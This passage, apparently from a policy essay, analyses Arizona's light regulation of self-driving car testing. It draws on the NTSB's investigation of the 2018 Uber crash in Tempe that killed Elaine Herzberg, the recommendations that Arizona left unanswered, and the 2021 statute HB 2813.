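The second reading better describes the 2018 order's practical effect, but it also needs a correction, because the 2015 order had already allowed cars with nobody inside. The 2018 order gave companies a clearer legal footing for running these cars if they submitted a statement, which nobody checked. It also changed the safeguard for them from a remote operator to the car's own ability to stop. Supervision of cars with a safety driver remained as loose as before.

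### Who would answer for a death

In the week after Ducey signed the order, Phoenix New Times asked his staff whether the state would be liable if a fully autonomous test car negligently killed someone. Adams and Scarpinato said it would not, despite the state's promotion of the technology. They said the company operating the car would be responsible and could be criminally liable just as a person could, noting that the order's definition of a "person" included corporations. The company would also have to pay the car's traffic tickets.

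This was a clearer answer than Arizona officials had given before. The prospect of prosecution may make a company more careful, but prosecutors and courts, not the governor's staff, would decide whether it had committed a crime. The question was about a fully autonomous vehicle, and the published answer does not address cars with a safety driver, where prosecutors could charge the driver instead of the company.

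## The Tempe death and the judgement on Arizona's oversight

Shortly before 10 p.m. on Sunday, 18 March 2018, an Uber ATG Volvo was driving itself north on Mill Avenue in Tempe at about 45 mph, with one safety driver on board. Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The car hit her at 39 mph and killed her.

### What failed in the car

The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data. The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but Uber ATG had not designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. It classified her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded its record of where she had been, so it could not determine that she was crossing. It recognised an imminent collision only 1.2 seconds before impact.

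Even then, the car did not brake hard. Uber ATG was worried about false alarms, so it had programmed a one-second pause before any emergency braking. During the pause, the system would check the hazard or the safety driver would take over. After it, the system could brake hard only if that would still prevent the collision. By then hard braking could not prevent it, so 0.2 seconds before impact the system sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. Uber ATG had also turned off Volvo's automatic emergency braking during tests, to avoid possible interference between the radars.

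The safety driver was streaming a television show on her phone. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. She last looked down about six seconds before impact and looked up about one second before it. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and react in time to prevent the crash.

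Until the autumn of 2017, Uber ATG put a second employee in the passenger seat to record how the system behaved. It then removed that employee, which allowed it to run more cars, and gave the safety driver a tablet that simplified the note-taking. The NTSB considered the removal the loss of a safeguard, because a second person can spot a hazard and reminds the driver to pay attention.

Uber ATG had already caught 18 drivers breaking its phone ban between April 2017 and February 2018. It retrained nine and dismissed nine. But it usually checked in-car video only after someone reported a possible violation, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this driver's recordings. Arizona's rules allowed Uber ATG to remove the second employee and disable Volvo's braking without telling any official.

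### The suspension and the prosecutions

Uber ATG stopped all its road tests the day after the crash. On 26 March Ducey directed ADOT to suspend the company's self-driving tests in Arizona. In his letter to Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, he called the crash video "disturbing and alarming". He wrote that he expected public safety to be the top priority of everyone operating the technology in Arizona, and that the crash was "an unquestionable failure to comply with this expectation".

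Arizona had few rules that Ducey could accuse Uber of breaking, so he relied on an expectation. The suspension had little immediate effect because the cars were already off the road. Uber ATG closed its Tempe operation in May.

Weeks before the crash, Ducey's staff had said that a company could be criminally liable if its fully autonomous car negligently killed someone. That statement was about cars without a driver, and Uber's car had a safety driver. Maricopa County's prosecutors had a conflict of interest, so the Yavapai County Attorney reviewed the case and in March 2019 found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. A grand jury charged the safety driver, an Uber employee, with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, the only criminal penalty in the case.

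Uber reportedly settled with Herzberg's family, according to FreightWaves' *Uber’s “inadequate safety culture” contributed to fatal crash*. Her husband and daughter also brought a claim against the city of Tempe over a brick median path that looked like a place to cross. Signs there directed pedestrians to the crosswalk, and the city replaced the path with rocks after the crash.

### The NTSB's ruling

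On 19 November 2019, the NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was the safety driver's failure to watch the road and supervise the system, because her own phone had "visually distracted" her throughout the trip.

The NTSB then listed three contributing failures by Uber ATG: inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks, ineffective oversight of its safety drivers, and inadequate measures against automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop watching a system closely when it rarely fails. It attributed all three to the company's "inadequate safety culture". Uber ATG had no safety division and no formal safety plan, and its head of operations also served as safety manager without experience in the field.

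The NTSB also named as factors ADOT's "insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing" and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

The state therefore comes well down the NTSB's list. The NTSB also does not assign legal fault, and federal law bars the use of its reports as evidence in a damages suit over the crash. Its criticism of ADOT is fair, because the department had the power to make rules and had not used it. But it is slightly odd that the NTSB named ADOT and left out the governor, who had set the policy and given the department its instructions. His 2015 order did not tell ADOT to require applications.

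In a separate, broader finding, the NTSB faulted Arizona for having no "safety-focused application-approval process" when the crash happened and for failing to develop one in the twenty months that followed. Other companies could still test in the state as Uber ATG had.

Board members were at least as hard on the federal government. Jennifer Homendy said of NHTSA that "they've put technology advancement here before saving lives" (*Agency decries robotic car tests*, Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, 2019). NHTSA had subtitled its voluntary guidance "A Vision for Safety", which Homendy called "a vision for lax safety", according to The Nation Thailand. NHTSA answered, correctly, that all vehicles on the road "require a fully attentive operator at all times", but the Tempe car's operator had not been attentive.

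The board's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, wrote in a concurring statement that the crash was "predictable and avoidable". He pointed out that the safety driver had made the same trip 73 times without trouble, which is how complacency develops.

Arizona could reasonably say that NHTSA had left it without standards to apply, but the NTSB concluded that states needed their own reviews because there were no federal standards.

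### Would stricter rules have stopped the Tempe car?

The NTSB made two recommendations to Arizona. The first, H-19-49, was to require developers to apply before testing and submit a plan for managing the risks of crashes and inattentive operators, including measures to prevent crashes or make them less severe. The second, H-19-50, was to have a task group of experts evaluate each application before the state granted a permit.

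The Tempe car would probably have passed the four rules in the 2015 order. The safety driver worked for Uber and had a valid licence, and the NTSB reported no problem with the car's insurance. The order also required someone to monitor the vehicle, though this rule may have applied only to university pilot programmes. The driver was nominally doing so but arguably broke the rule, and the state had no way of noticing this before the crash.

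The 2018 order required no written statement for a car with a person inside, so Uber only had to follow existing law. Arizona bans drivers from watching video, so the safety driver appears to have broken state law that night, but this came to light only afterwards. A written statement would not have helped much, because a company only had to promise that its car would stop safely if the system failed, and the Tempe car's system reported no failure during the trip.

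Of the three, only the recommended application would have raised the problem of inattentive operators in advance, because Uber ATG would have had to explain in writing how it kept a lone safety driver attentive. Its measures were a phone ban, three weeks of training and an instruction to keep hands hovering over the wheel. A competent reviewer might have asked how often supervisors watched the video, what had replaced the second employee, and why Volvo's emergency braking was off.

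Pennsylvania's experience suggests that such reviews can have some effect. After the crash, its transport department began reviewing safety plans under a voluntary permit scheme, and all six companies that applied had to supply more information before they got a permit. A company that wanted to test above 25 mph needed either a second operator or enhanced training for a lone operator. Uber ATG got a permit and returned to the road in December 2018 with two people in each car, a top speed of 25 mph and a camera that sounded a chime when the driver looked away. The company's own reviews had prompted many of these changes, so not all of them can be attributed to Pennsylvania's review.

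Requiring an application might not have saved Herzberg. Uber ATG could have submitted a convincing plan and then failed to follow it, as it did with its drug-testing policy. Reviewers might have accepted a single operator, or approved two and never learned that the company later removed one. The NTSB acknowledged that no comprehensive study had measured whether state rules make testing safer. It also noted criticism of California's disengagement reports, which may encourage companies to let a system keep driving when it should hand over control.

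The more modest case for the recommendations is that a reviewer might have demanded measures that could have changed the outcome. Volvo's simulations suggested that its standard braking system might have prevented the crash or made it less severe, and in Uber ATG's own simulation, its revised software braked in time. Arizona had no procedure for requesting such measures.

### The institute and the 2021 statute

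Arizona's first institutional response was an order Ducey signed on 11 October 2018, calling for an Institute of Automated Mobility led by representatives of the state's commerce, transport and academic bodies. The institute was to study the technology, develop infrastructure and work with the state on policy recommendations. It could have supplied expertise for the NTSB's task group, but the order did not require companies to submit applications for experts to review.

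On 1 February 2021, the NTSB (2021) repeated its criticism of Arizona in comments to federal regulators. Seven weeks later, Ducey signed the Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2813* (2021), which put the state's approach into statute. Three years after Herzberg's death, hardly any legislator in either party opposed the light rules. The bill had passed the House 59–0 and the Senate 26–1, according to the Arizona House of Representatives' summary, *HB 2813*.

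The statute adopts neither of the NTSB's recommendations:

| What the NTSB recommended | What HB 2813 requires |
|---|---|
| An application before testing with a safety driver | No application; the driver must have a licence and be able to take over |
| An application before testing with no driver | A plan for dealing with police and a written statement, neither of which needs approval |
| A plan to manage the risk of crashes | No such plan; for driverless cars, a statement that the car will reach a minimal risk condition if its system fails |
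| A plan to manage operator inattentiveness | Nothing |
| Measures to prevent crashes or reduce their severity | Nothing beyond the same statement |
| Review by a task group of experts | Nothing |
| A permit before testing begins | No permit; ADOT can order driverless cars to stop if the paperwork is missing |

HB 2813 keeps the 2018 order's requirement that a company running driverless cars state that the cars can obey traffic law, and accept that it may be cited if they do not. It adds a requirement that a driverless car stop after a crash and stay at the scene until the police have been contacted and the owner's details passed on. These provisions help officers deal with a crash but do not require anyone to examine a company's testing beforehand.

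Other clauses make stricter supervision harder. Cities and counties may not impose requirements on autonomous vehicles, with some exceptions for airports, so Tempe could not require a second operator on its streets. ADOT and the Department of Public Safety are the only state agencies that can enforce the law, and they may not make rules that are "unreasonable or unduly burdensome". If ADOT tried to introduce the application the NTSB recommended by rule, a company could argue that the rule was both.

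The statute also lets ADOT restrict a car for safety reasons, but the department first needs evidence that the car is probably "not in safe mechanical condition" and likely to endanger people. It then requests information, considers the reply and, if still concerned, sends the owner a notice explaining what they must correct. It can suspend the registration only if the owner fails to certify a correction in time or the certification proves false. The owner can also ask for a hearing and then go to court.

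Ducey had suspended Uber's whole fleet by letter eight days after the crash. The new procedure covers individual vehicles and would be hard to apply to the Tempe case, because investigators found no mechanical defect in the Volvo. ADOT could argue that a software problem counts as a mechanical condition, since the statute lists adjustments to the automated driving system as an example of a correction. It would be harder to argue that an employee's inattention counts as one.

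One clause may even have weakened the law on safety drivers. The statute treats an engaged automated driving system as the driver under traffic law, with no exception for cars that have a person at the wheel. A safety driver caught watching television could therefore argue that the ban on drivers watching video no longer applied to her. The clause does not mention general criminal offences such as endangerment.

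### Where the recommendations stand

The NTSB (2019) sent both recommendations to Ducey on 11 December 2019 and asked for a reply within 90 days. More than three years later, after Ducey had left office, the NTSB (2023) still listed them as "Open—Await Response", which suggests that Arizona had not sent a substantive answer. In March 2020, NHTSA answered the two recommendations it had received, but the NTSB classified them as "Open—Unacceptable Response".

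The NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*, an undated web page, gives closure dates as late as September 2024 but none for the recommendations to Arizona, so those are most likely still open. The NTSB has closed two other recommendations from the Tempe investigation. In one, it asked the association of state motor vehicle administrators to tell its members about the crash and encourage them to require applications. In the other, it asked Uber ATG, since acquired by another developer, to finish setting up a safety management system.

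Federal rules have not filled the gap either. The Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2025) reports that states take various approaches, with limited guidance from NHTSA. By then the agency had finalised only one rule related to automated vehicle technologies. It has used its investigation and recall powers, which generally apply once cars are on the road.

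### Waymo's record and the case for light rules

Defenders of Arizona's approach point to the industry's growth there and to Waymo's safety record. In published analyses, Waymo has found that its driverless cars have far fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. This is strong evidence that a mature driverless system can drive more safely than people, as Arizona's officials hoped in 2016.

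Waymo's good record is much weaker evidence about Arizona's rules. Waymo also operates in California, which requires permits, so its record is compatible with both strict and light rules. Uber ATG tested under the same Arizona rules as Waymo but had far worse safety management, which the state left to the companies. A review before testing matters most for the weakest company, the sort that Ducey's spokesman had called "Joe's Driverless Car Company".

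Waymo's figures also cover cars with no driver, whereas the failure in Tempe was in the supervision of a prototype. A better test would compare crash rates across many developers in states with different rules. Arizona has made that difficult by not requiring companies to report their mileage or how often safety drivers take over. Without such data, critics cannot show that permits have reduced deaths either.

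The two states differ in how readily they can restrict a company's driverless cars. In October 2023, California's DMV suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, after one of its cars struck and dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. Cruise then paused its driverless cars nationwide. To impose a similar restriction under HB 2813, ADOT would first have to ask the company for information, conclude that its cars were mechanically unsafe and allow time to correct the fault.
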